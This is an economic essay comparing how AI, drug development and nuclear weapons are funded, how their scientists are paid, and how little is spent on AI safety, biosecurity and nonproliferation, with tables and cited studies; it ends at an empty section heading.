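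Suppose a drug has a 10 percent chance of paying $10 billion after ten years, and an AI product has a 50 percent chance of paying the same sum after two years.

- Drug: 0.10 × $10 billion / 1.10^10 = $0.39 billion
- AI product: 0.50 × $10 billion / 1.10^2 = $4.1 billion

The AI product is worth almost 11 times as much as the drug. Its better odds make it five times as valuable, and the shorter wait roughly doubles that. The drug would have to pay about $107 billion to match it. The next table shows the values, in billions of dollars, for different odds and delays.

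| Years until payment | 10% chance | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 2.07 | 4.13 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 1.93 |
| 15 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

The drug's figures are close to the industry's record. About 8 percent of drugs that enter trials are approved, and *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of delays in medical research, lists one estimate of 10 to 17 years from discovery to market. The AI figures are only illustrative, because AI products have no comparable record. They may also be too optimistic, because although AI companies book revenue quickly, OpenAI is still losing money.

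These values leave out the cost of each project, which biotechnology investors can limit by stopping when a drug fails a trial. In the earlier example, taking one drug through all three phases costs $125 million, but the expected cost of each drug that enters Phase 1 is only about $30 million, because most drugs fail before the expensive Phase 3. The builder of a data centre has fewer chances to stop, because most of the money is spent on construction and chips before any customer pays.

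Large companies can also spread the risk. Arrow noted that a corporation with many small projects acts as its own insurer. A drug company with 20 unrelated candidates, each with a 10 percent chance of success, has an 88 percent chance that at least one will succeed. A power company that can afford only one reactor can't spread its risk this way.

### Evidence from cancer trials

It is hard to tell whether delay itself discourages investors, because slow projects are often scientifically difficult too. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) separate the two in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* by studying cancer drugs. A cancer drug trial usually has to show that patients live longer, so it takes more time when the patients were likely to survive for years anyway.

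Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show the difference between research that private investors fund and research they leave to the state. A biotechnology company paid for a 3-year trial of a drug for patients whose cancer had spread. The National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread.

The same pattern appears across all the trials that Budish and colleagues counted in the institute's registry from 1973 to 2011:

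| Trials for | Patients alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | Few | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer that has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Preventing cancer | Not applicable | About 500 |

When the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9 percent fewer trials. The relationship held after Budish and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients. But this might be because researchers have fewer promising ideas for treating early cancers, or because patients want those treatments less.

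Regulators often approve drugs for leukaemia and lymphoma based on blood and bone-marrow measurements, so companies don't have to wait to see how long patients live. Blood cancers with high survival rates don't have the shortage of trials found in other cancers with high survival rates, as they would if science or demand explained it. Among the deadliest cancers, where the measurements save little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials, which suggests that blood cancers are not just easier to study. Budish and colleagues estimate from this comparison that a one-year change in delay changes the amount of research by 7 to 23 percent.

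Public funders also prefer shorter trials, since patients benefit sooner, but private funders prefer them more strongly. When patients' survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9 percent fewer public trials and 13 percent fewer private ones. Almost all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were publicly funded. The registry listed no sponsor for about half of all trials. This weakens the comparison, but would bias it only if the share of trials with no listed sponsor varied with patients' survival.

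Delay could hurt private investors more because managers may be too impatient or because the patent may run out. American patents last 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin. Suppose a drug earns $1 billion a year until its patent expires. At a 10 percent discount rate, it is worth $6 billion today if it goes on sale 3 years after filing, but only $0.3 billion if it goes on sale after 18 years. The slower drug would be worth $1.4 billion if it had the same 17 years of protection as the faster one, so losing patent time removes most of the value that remains after discounting for the delay. American law can restore some of that time, which makes the real effect smaller.

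The trials do not show how much each reason matters. Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, acknowledges that the estimates "cannot speak directly to patents". She and her colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost 890,000 years of life because of the missing research, a loss worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. This estimate is less certain than the evidence on trials, because they attribute the difference in survival gains between blood cancers and other cancers to delay. The survival gains do fit the theory. From 1973 to 2003, survival improved for both mild and deadly blood cancers, while the improvement in other cancers was mostly among the deadly ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015).

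Budish and colleagues found the effect of delay on investment even when they compared different stages of the same cancer. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a study of cancer trials in the world's poorest countries, reports contrary evidence. Companies there mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, three of which have high survival rates even at a fairly advanced stage. This is a weak objection, because these cancers are also very common and therefore promise large sales.

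### The breadth of the market

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one used across most of the economy. *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure* (Ding, 2022) gives three characteristics, which come from 1995 work by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. The technology keeps improving, it has many uses, and it becomes more valuable as other industries invent things that work with it.

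A technology with many uses can earn more revenue from the same investment. If an AI model costs $1 billion to develop and serves only one industry, the developer has to recover the whole cost from that industry. If the model serves 20 industries, the developer needs an average of only $50 million from each and can survive if a few lose interest. The developer of a drug for a rare disease has no other customers to fall back on.

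Breadth also makes it harder for investors to keep the returns. A hospital that wants to use AI needs its own data, trained staff and new procedures, which the AI developer cannot supply alone. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that the inventors of a general-purpose technology and the industries that use it each ignore some of the benefit to the other, so both invest too little. Some AI companies have responded by giving tools away, as Google and Facebook did with the software frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch. This helped AI spread into industries the two companies could not have served themselves.

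Ding points out that every general-purpose technology is dual-use but many dual-use technologies are not general-purpose. Nuclear technology is one of them. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy and that the technology's most important political use is in weapons. Biotechnology falls in between. Some studies Ding cites find that it could become general-purpose, and the large sums raised by companies such as Isomorphic Labs suggest that investors value a method with many uses. But each resulting drug still has to pass trials for a particular disease.

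A broad civilian market can also replace the military as an early customer. The economist Vernon Ruttan studied six technologies and found that military demand had been important in developing general-purpose ones. Ding offers electricity as a counterexample, because it advanced in the United States without military purchases. Private demand may not always be enough, but AI has had enough of it for companies to lead from an early stage.

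### What more money buys

Investors will commit more money if they can predict what it will buy. AI developers have found that a language model's errors fall fairly smoothly as they train it with more computing power and data. They can test this relationship on small models before paying for a large one. This helps them predict the large model's errors, but not what customers will pay for the improvement.

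Drug companies have no equivalent, because doubling the budget for a Phase 3 trial does not make the drug work. The extra money could pay to test a second drug, but that one will probably fail too. More money therefore raises the expected number of successes without making any one project a safe investment.

Once the Manhattan Project had working plants, more money bought more nuclear weapons fairly predictably, because more plants produced more uranium and plutonium. The value of extra weapons is less clear. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the main strategic change comes when a country gets its first weapon, while AI gains value with each improvement. Their contrast is too sharp, because the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of warheads. Still, a government can decide that it has enough weapons, while an AI company can usually find buyers for a better model.

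### The fear of losing the market

A company with a secure monopoly has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because a new product would replace profits the company already earns. Arrow proved this for inventions that reduce costs. Suppose a monopoly earns $6 billion a year and could earn $8 billion with a new technology. It would gain only $2 billion a year by investing, while a newcomer that took over the market would gain $8 billion.

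The result changes if the monopoly is not secure. If a rival would otherwise introduce the technology and leave the company with $1 billion, investing is worth $7 billion a year. A search company that fears losing users to a chatbot is in roughly this position and may spend heavily on AI even if its profits barely grow.

Drug companies face a similar threat when patents expire, but they know the date in advance and can buy a replacement drug. Makers of warhead parts have little to fear from foreign companies, because their own government will not buy from foreign suppliers. Rivalry between states affects how much the government orders.

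### Civil nuclear power, China and the biotechnology slump

Civil nuclear power is legal and has customers everywhere, but private investors have avoided it for decades. American power companies ordered many reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, when regulators usually let them recover their costs from customers. Investors became much more cautious after costs rose and some states opened their electricity markets to competition. The newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

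Delays make a reactor more expensive even when the construction bill stays the same. If a company spends $10 billion evenly over five years and pays 10 percent a year for capital, it has to recover about $12.2 billion by the time the reactor opens. Over ten years, that rises to $15.9 billion. The owner cannot simply charge more for its electricity, because customers can also get power from gas, wind or solar plants.

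Private investors therefore need more than a lawful market. Their recent return supports this, since it followed long contracts with technology companies that reduced the risk of having no customers, and public loans also helped.

State guidance funds have put more money into Chinese AI companies than private investors have, although the technology is the same as in the United States. The characteristics of AI explain why private investors are willing to fund it, but they cannot by themselves explain who pays, because a government can invest alongside those investors to reach its own goals.

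Ding found that Chinese AI policy differed from the usual picture of state planning. The government encouraged companies to share software openly, and its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 was the first to mention open source. The military had limited relevance to AI development. Chinese state funding is therefore more like support for a civilian industry than a weapons programme.

Biotechnology is a test of whether these conditions can explain sudden changes in investment. Biotechnology companies raised very large sums in 2020 and 2021, after COVID-19 vaccines succeeded quickly and while interest rates were near zero. Funding then fell, although drugs still took about as long to develop and failed about as often.

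Higher interest rates explain some of the fall. If the discount rate rises from 8 to 12 percent, the drug in the earlier example loses 30 percent of its value, while the AI product loses 7 percent. But stock-market listings fell by much more than 30 percent, to eight in 2025. Staged finance probably made the slump worse, because when the stock market closes to new companies, investors at every earlier stage become more cautious. The six conditions explain long-run differences between fields better than they explain the timing of booms.

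### Other explanations

Regulation is the most obvious alternative explanation, and the blood-cancer trials show that it matters. Drug companies need approval before they can sell and reactor owners need a licence, while most AI companies can release a product when they choose. But regulation works largely by adding delay, and it cannot explain most drug failures, because most unsuccessful drugs drop out during trials and never reach the regulator's final review.

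The present-value example gives a rough idea of how an approval process would affect the value of an AI product. If regulators required two more years of testing, the product's value would fall by 17 percent, from $4.1 billion to $3.4 billion, which is still almost nine times the value of the drug. The true loss could be larger, because a model may be out of date after two years.

Low interest rates helped AI companies in 2021 but do not explain the later boom. Corporate investment in AI fell after 2021 as rates rose, but by 2025 it far exceeded its earlier peak, even though rates were still well above their 2021 level. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 better explains the recovery, though the timing does not show whether investors learned something true about AI or became too enthusiastic.

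Rivalry between states explains why governments buy nuclear weapons that will never earn anything. It explains American AI spending less well, because most of the money is private, though rivalry may still encourage private investors. CNAS warns that a dominant AI provider could become too big to fail, and investors who expect a government rescue will take larger risks.

Investor error is the hardest explanation to rule out. The six conditions describe what investors expect, and investors may be wrong about the odds, the delay or the size of the market. If so, the same conditions imply that they will withdraw their money once the mistake becomes clear. Governments might continue funding the technology because they don't need a financial return.

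### Can AI companies keep their returns?

The most serious doubt about AI is whether the investors who fund it can capture the returns (appropriability). The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply since 2022, and companies can now download capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can run or modify. CNAS considers it very uncertain how customers will divide between open and closed models, and how much of the market will go to cheap AI that is good enough. Horowitz and Kahn say that open models close behind the leaders might handle most business uses.

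How much this matters depends on how long a developer stays ahead. Suppose an AI product has a 50 percent chance of earning a profit of $2 billion a year for five years, starting two years from now. An equally good open model would end those profits, and the discount rate is again 10 percent.

| Years of profit before an open model catches up | Value today |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.8 billion |
| 2 | $1.6 billion |
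| 3 | $2.3 billion |
| 5 | $3.4 billion |

If the product costs $2 billion to develop, the company needs a lead of almost three years to break even. A drug company can rely on its patent for much of that time, but an AI company has to keep producing better models, each of which costs more money.

Revenue can rise even when prices fall. If the price halves and customers buy three times as much, revenue rises by half. Anthropic earned about seven times as much revenue in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025, so demand for its models has more than made up for any price cuts. But profit also depends on the cost of computing.

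Leading developers keep some advantages even when open models are available. Some customers will pay more for the best model when mistakes are expensive, and a company that has built its software around one supplier may not want to switch. Few competitors can afford the computing power needed to train a leading model. But these advantages are weaker than a patent, because a competitor with enough money can lawfully build a similar product.

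Other companies could profit even if model developers do not. Chip makers have already earned large revenues from AI, according to CNAS. Cloud companies can rent out computers to run open models as well as closed ones, and Meta can use AI to sell more advertising without charging for the model. If developers' profits fall, private investment might therefore move to other parts of the industry.

That would leave open who pays to train the most advanced models. If competitors can copy each advance before its developer recovers the cost, AI faces the problem Nelson and Arrow described in basic research, where nobody wants to pay for a discovery that benefits everyone. Companies that profit from AI in other ways could still fund the work, as Alphabet and Meta do now. Developers without another business would need government funding or investors willing to accept losses.

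## What scientists and engineers are paid in each field

AI companies pay their researchers far more than drug companies, weapons laboratories or universities pay theirs. The gap exists mainly because AI researchers work with very expensive computing equipment and several rich companies compete to hire them. But the most famous pay comparison exaggerates the gap.

### Deitke and Oppenheimer

In 2025 Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, $250 million over four years. Slashdot's *Top AI Salaries Dwarf Those of the Manhattan Project*, quoting an Ars Technica article, compares this with the pay of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer earned about $10,000 in 1943, or $190,865 in 2025 prices. The offer to Deitke averages $62.5 million a year, 327 times as much.

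Deitke has confirmed that he joined Meta, according to Benzinga's *'Zuck Reached Out And We Chatted'*. The New York Times got the amount from unnamed sources. *Meta Offers ₹2,182 Crore To 24-Year-Old AI Genius* (Kanchwala, 2025) reports that Deitke had already turned down $125 million. Meta's packages usually combine a salary, a signing bonus and shares (Fortune, 2025), so their final value depends partly on the share price.

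A reported offer can differ greatly from what someone earns. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, up to $1.5 billion over six years. That total assumed the highest possible bonuses and a strong rise in Meta's shares, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Meta's spokesman called the description inaccurate. Xataka's *Mark Zuckerberg fichó a un experto en IA* reports that Tulloch refused the offer, joined a few months later for an undisclosed amount, and left after 11 months.

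The ratio of 327 also adjusts only for inflation, although wages have risen much faster than prices since 1943. Oppenheimer earned about five times the average American wage of his time. Five times today's average is roughly $400,000, and using that figure would reduce the ratio to about 155.

Even then, the comparison is between one of the highest private offers ever reported and one government salary, so it is little guide to what ordinary researchers in either field earn. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counts at least 16 scientists and engineers whom Meta hired from other companies in 2025. Ten came from OpenAI, and Meta offered none of them the $300 million packages described in some reports.

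### Pay at AI companies

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported in Teknofilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado*. That is about $1.3 million per employee at a yearly rate. Shares made up about $1.1 billion of the quarterly cost. The rest, about $460,000 a year per employee, covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

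This average includes sales and office staff, so it is not a researcher's salary. It probably understates the cost per person, because it uses the number of employees at the end of a quarter in which Anthropic was growing quickly. It also leaves out some shares that employees could receive only once the company was listed. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* reports that Anthropic expected to record $8.2 billion for these shares on the day of its IPO and another $24.1 billion over about two years. Together these equal about $6 million per employee, though the company will not have divided them evenly.

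The value of a share award depends heavily on when it is measured. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts chief executive Dario Amodei's pay for 2025 at $17.96 million, including $9.26 million in restricted shares. Those 1.717 million shares would have been worth about $143 million at the IPO price of $83. The chief financial officer received no new shares that year and earned $720,250.

OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, reports that this was 34 times the typical figure for large technology companies before they went public. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* puts research scientists' salaries alone at $245,000 to $685,000, based on the company's visa applications.

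Pay was higher still at OpenAI's British subsidiary, which had an average of 110 employees in 2025. Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) reports £87.4 million in salaries and £167.8 million in share awards. Including pensions and other benefits, the average was £2.3 million per person, or about $3.1 million. Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) puts the previous year's average at $1.47 million. A few highly paid researchers could have raised the average in such a small office.

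Employees of an unlisted company cannot freely sell their shares. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* reports that OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025, which they could do only because the company arranged a sale.

The most sought-after engineers earn more than these averages. Slashdot's *AI Arms Race Drives Engineer Pay To More Than $10 Million*, quoting the Financial Times, gave typical packages of $3 million to $7 million in July 2025, with some above $10 million a year. That range can't describe the average employee, because Anthropic's cost per person was much lower even a year later.

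### Pay in biotechnology, weapons laboratories and universities

Pay in the other fields is much lower and varies less. According to employer surveys by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median wage in May 2024 was about $101,000 for medical scientists, $104,000 for biochemists and biophysicists, and $161,000 for managers of scientific research. These figures cover universities and hospitals as well as companies, and they exclude shares, which can make the founders of a successful biotechnology company rich.

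The contractors that run the American weapons laboratories can pay more than the civil service, where employees on the main pay scale can earn no more than $197,200 in 2026. Los Alamos commonly advertises jobs for experienced scientists at between $100,000 and $250,000. The government will reimburse contractors for up to $671,000 of each employee's pay for 2025.

| Post | Yearly pay | What the figure includes |
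|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employee in London, average, 2025 | $3.1 million | Salary, shares and benefits |
| Anthropic employee, average, 2026 | $1.3 million | All personnel costs, about two-thirds shares |
| OpenAI research scientist | $245,000–$685,000 | Salary only |
| Experienced scientist at Los Alamos | About $100,000–$250,000 | Salary only |
| US civil servant, top of the main scale, 2026 | $197,200 | Salary only |
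| American full professor, average, 2022–23 | About $150,000 | Salary only |
| American nuclear engineer, median, 2024 | $128,000 | Wages only |
| American medical scientist, median, 2024 | $101,000 | Wages only |
| New postdoctoral researcher on an NIH fellowship, 2025 | $62,000 | Stipend only |

The gap is smaller for salaries alone, with a research scientist at OpenAI earning about two to seven times the median medical scientist's wage. Most of the difference between the fields therefore comes from shares, whose value depends on investors' expectations of AI.

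### How capital raises the value of a researcher

An employer can afford to pay a person up to the value that person adds. In AI, much of that value comes from making expensive chips and data centres more productive:

value added per year = improvement in productivity × yearly spending on capital

Meta's capital expenditure was $72.2 billion in 2025. If a researcher made the equipment it bought 0.1 percent more productive, Meta could get the same results for about $72 million less, which would more than cover the $62.5 million a year it reportedly offered Deitke. At $140 billion, the midpoint of Meta's planned range for 2026, the same improvement would be worth $140 million.

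The calculation assumes that the equipment is worth what it cost and that nobody else would have made the improvement. If the next-best candidate would have achieved 0.09 percent, hiring the better one adds only 0.01 percent, or $7 million. Meta would then have little reason to pay $62.5 million unless the next-best candidate was also very expensive.

AI companies have an unusually large amount of capital per employee. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. That is about $170 million per employee, spread over many years. Pay is small by comparison. Anthropic's personnel costs were about 15 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from more than twice revenue in 2023.

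But large budgets do not always lead to high pay. The next table applies the same 0.1 percent improvement to other employers. The Manhattan Project's figures are in current prices, Merck's figure is its 2024 research budget, and the university laboratory is an invented example.

| Employer | Yearly spending | Value of a 0.1% improvement | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | $72.2 billion | $72 million | $62.5 million (reported offer) |
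| American nuclear weapons programme, 2026 | $20.4 billion | $20 million | Usually under $250,000 |
| Merck | $17.9 billion | $18 million | About $101,000 (median medical scientist) |
| Manhattan Project | $9 billion | $9 million | $190,865 (Oppenheimer) |
| University laboratory | $1 million | $1,000 | About $150,000 (full professor) |

By this measure, Oppenheimer would have earned his salary by improving the Manhattan Project by 0.002 percent. An employer would pay a scientist at most the value they add, but it must pay at least enough to keep them from working elsewhere. That minimum depends on competition for scientists.

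In drug research, employers also have trouble identifying who adds the most value. By the time trials show whether a scientist's idea produced a useful drug, many other people will have worked on it. An AI company, by contrast, can often find out within weeks whether a new training method is better.

### Superstars and competing employers

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) why small differences in talent can lead to huge differences in pay. In his account, this happens when customers cannot replace one excellent performer with several mediocre ones and the performer can serve a large market at little extra cost. A popular singer, for example, does about the same work to make a recording whether a thousand people buy it or a million.

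AI research fits both conditions fairly well. Ten average researchers may never find an improvement that one very good researcher would, and once someone finds a better training method, a company can use it on all its chips. Suppose one researcher can raise productivity by 1.1 percent and another by 1 percent. The difference is worth $100,000 to a company with $100 million of equipment, but $72 million to Meta.

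Competition determines how much of this value the researcher receives. If a researcher is worth $72 million a year to Meta and $60 million to Google, Meta has to offer at least $60 million. If Meta were the only AI company and the researcher could otherwise earn $200,000 at a university, Meta could hire them for slightly more than $200,000.

Tulloch's career shows how much this competition has grown. In 2016 OpenAI offered him about $300,000 a year, but he stayed at Facebook (now Meta), which paid him $800,000, according to Xataka. By 2025 he had worked at OpenAI and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, which Meta tried to buy before approaching its staff individually. Another co-founder, Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in 2026 and moved to Meta that August, as Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*.

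One company's job offers can also raise pay for employees who stay at another. After Meta hired more than 20 OpenAI employees, OpenAI paid retention bonuses in August 2025, some worth millions of dollars. It also dropped a rule that made new employees wait six months before they began to earn their shares. Jacobs puts OpenAI's share awards at 46 percent of revenue in 2025, compared with 15 percent at Google before its IPO.

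Employers may still pay too much. When several companies estimate what a researcher is worth, the highest bidder has probably overestimated, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Meta may also have valued keeping researchers away from its rivals, which would make an offer worthwhile to Meta without making AI research more productive overall.

AI systems could change this market. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that, since April 2026, Anthropic's own use of Claude has been worth more each month than its personnel costs, excluding shares. This comparison values the use at customer prices, which may be well above Anthropic's own costs for it. If Claude does work that engineers used to do, the company may need fewer of them. But engineers who direct many AI agents control more computing power, so the best of them could become even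 more valuable.

### The weapons scientist's position

The government is the only lawful buyer of nuclear weapons scientists' specialist knowledge, a situation economists call a monopsony. Different contractors run Los Alamos and the other American weapons laboratories, but the same agency pays for their work, so the laboratories cannot outbid one another for scientists as Meta and OpenAI do.

Secrecy further weakens nuclear weapons scientists' bargaining position. An AI researcher who changes jobs cannot lawfully take a former employer's code, but can use general knowledge of what works. In the United States, a weapons designer who passes Restricted Data to an unauthorised person commits a crime, punishable by up to life in prison if the aim was to harm the country. Scientists who have done classified work for many years may also have few publications to show another employer.

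Nuclear weapons laboratories have to compete with civilian employers for new graduates, because a physicist who can simulate explosions can also work on climate models, financial software or AI. This competition keeps pay above the lowest level the government might like, even though nobody else can lawfully pay for the knowledge of warheads these scientists gain on the job.

Some scientists also accept lower pay for work they value. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Scott Stern, 2004) compared the offers received by biologists who had several at once, and found that jobs which allowed them to do and publish their own research paid roughly 25 percent less. That difference helps explain university pay, but it is far too small to account for the pay gap between a professor and a leading AI researcher.

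### Moves from universities and government

New AI researchers increasingly choose companies over universities. Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index found that about 41 percent of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities went into industry in 2011, nearly the same share as stayed in academia. In 2022, 71 percent went into industry, 20 percent stayed in academia, and very few joined governments.

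Professors have also moved to industry. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies were hiring eight times as many AI faculty as in 2006. Pay is only part of the reason. Companies also have computing power that universities cannot afford. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) studied the effect of these departures from 2004 to 2018 and found that students from the universities that lost AI professors founded fewer AI companies and raised less money for them.

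Government bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities have to hire from the same small group. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance that takes technical staff above normal civil service pay. The top of that range is about one-sixteenth of the average pay package at OpenAI's London office.

The institute has still hired some senior people from leading AI companies, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. It can offer them public service and access to models from several developers. A government can therefore recruit some experts for far less than their market pay, but filling a whole organisation this way is harder, as is keeping people who have families and mortgages in London.

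Paying employees in shares may also affect their judgement, because they lose money if their company stops developing a profitable but dangerous model. Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned AI research for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted he would not be happy, according to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*. Large payments can instead make people more independent once they have sold their shares, since they can afford to resign.

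### When the only buyer stopped paying

Soviet weapons scientists lost most of their income after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, because inflation eroded their salaries and their institutes often paid them months late. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, director of the nuclear weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, killed himself after struggling to find money for his staff's wages.

Western governments feared that other countries would hire former Soviet weapons scientists. In 1992 Russian authorities stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they prepared to fly to North Korea. These scientists had been well paid by Soviet standards, but once their government could no longer support them, only unlawful buyers were willing to pay for their specialist skills.

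The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which opened in 1994. Former weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, and foreign governments chose which ones to fund. The centre paid the scientists directly, so their institutes could not keep the money. Before Russia withdrew in 2015, the centre provided more than $800 million for projects involving about 70,000 people, or roughly $12,000 each, including equipment. Meta's reported offer to Deitke equals almost a third of the centre's total funding over that period.

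*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) tested whether such grants reduced the danger. Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, and about 20 percent said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were less likely to say so. The survey measured intentions, not actual moves, and scientists who won grants may have differed from the others in ways the survey missed.

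There is stronger evidence that small grants kept people in science. The investor George Soros funded emergency grants of $500 each for more than 28,000 Soviet scientists, at a total cost of about $14 million. Many of them earned less than $500 a year at the time. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) compares applicants just above and just below the number of publications needed to qualify. The two groups were otherwise similar, so later differences were probably due to the money. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cut-off and made them more likely to stay in research. But most recipients were civilian scientists, so the results may not apply fully to weapons designers.

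Other programmes spent their money less well. The US Department of Energy ran one that paired former Soviet institutes with American laboratories and companies. Congress's auditors found in 1999 that only 37 percent of the $63.5 million spent had reached the institutes. Most of the rest went to the American laboratories.

The auditors examined the programme again in 2007. More than half of the participants in the projects they reviewed had not claimed any experience with weapons, and some were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The American programme was meant to move people out of weapons work, but officials at several Russian weapons institutes said its grants helped them recruit and keep young scientists. Russia's economy had recovered by then, and its government could pay its own weapons scientists again.

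## What is spent on AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear nonproliferation

Protective spending, such as the Western grants to Russian weapons scientists, is far lower than capability spending in all three fields. In the American nuclear budget request for 2027, the ratio of weapons spending to protective spending is about 11 to 1. In AI, the ratio of capability spending to protective spending ranges from 12 to 1 to almost 700 to 1, depending on what one counts.

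### Why protection gets less money

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe is an externality, because it goes to people who did not pay for it. Suppose a safety project costs an AI company $200 million and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points. The project is worth $1 billion to the world. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its owners can lose no more than that. The project is therefore worth at most $100 million to them, and they will not pay for it.

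Competition makes this worse. Gilson (2026) reports that the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company cannot stop its rivals by slowing down, so it may decide to race too, especially if it thinks it is more careful than they are.

Governments have a similar problem. If AI threatened everyone, American safety research would protect every country, although Americans make up only about 4 percent of the world's population, and other governments could leave the United States to pay. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) contrasts this with COVID-19, when people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves and governments could give the vaccines they paid for to their own citizens first.

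Companies still have reason to pay for protection when enough of the benefit goes to them. An AI developer loses customers if its model leaks their data or gives dangerous advice, and it loses its lead if someone steals the model. Drug companies pay for safety trials because regulators will not approve a drug without them. These incentives are weakest for rare disasters that would harm the whole world, since no customer pays extra to prevent them.

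Companies in the same market also make different choices. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), outside reviewers gave failing grades to the AI companies xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. OpenAI did best at assessing risks because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers. The reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. A company with such a ban loses sales, while most of any benefit goes to others.

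### Who funds AI safety

Donors pay for most of the AI safety work done outside companies. The table gives estimates as of August 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Background | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises large donors | 60 | 350 |
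| OpenAI Foundation | Owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund backed by Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Funded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| AISTOF | Pools money from several donors for urgent projects | 10 | not given |
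| Manifund | Open platform for grants | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that began making grants in 2026 | 0 | 4 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants to individuals and new projects | 3 | not given |
| Total | | 554 | 1,780 |

If the forecasts are right, donors will give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Most of the forecasts are rough. Longview's forecast assumes that it will move as much money in the second half of the year as in the first. The OpenAI Foundation's is a guess based on the $130 million it has already granted and its plan to give $1 billion to all causes. Its work on AI includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. A few grants appear twice because some of these funders give to one another, but Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 covers only the grants it has published.

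Coefficient Giving provided 72 percent of the 2025 total, so AI safety groups depend heavily on one couple. Much of the new money also depends on the AI boom. If OpenAI's value fell sharply, the OpenAI Foundation would have less to give.

Public institutes have much smaller budgets. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, gave the country's AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million (about $80 million) a year until 2029/30. Inflation will reduce what that buys. DSIT says the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. Its budget is about a quarter of what OpenAI's London office spent on pay and shares in 2025. In the United States, Chevalier noted in September 2025 that Congress and the president were cutting spending on AI risk in their 2026 budgets.

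### What AI companies spend on safety themselves

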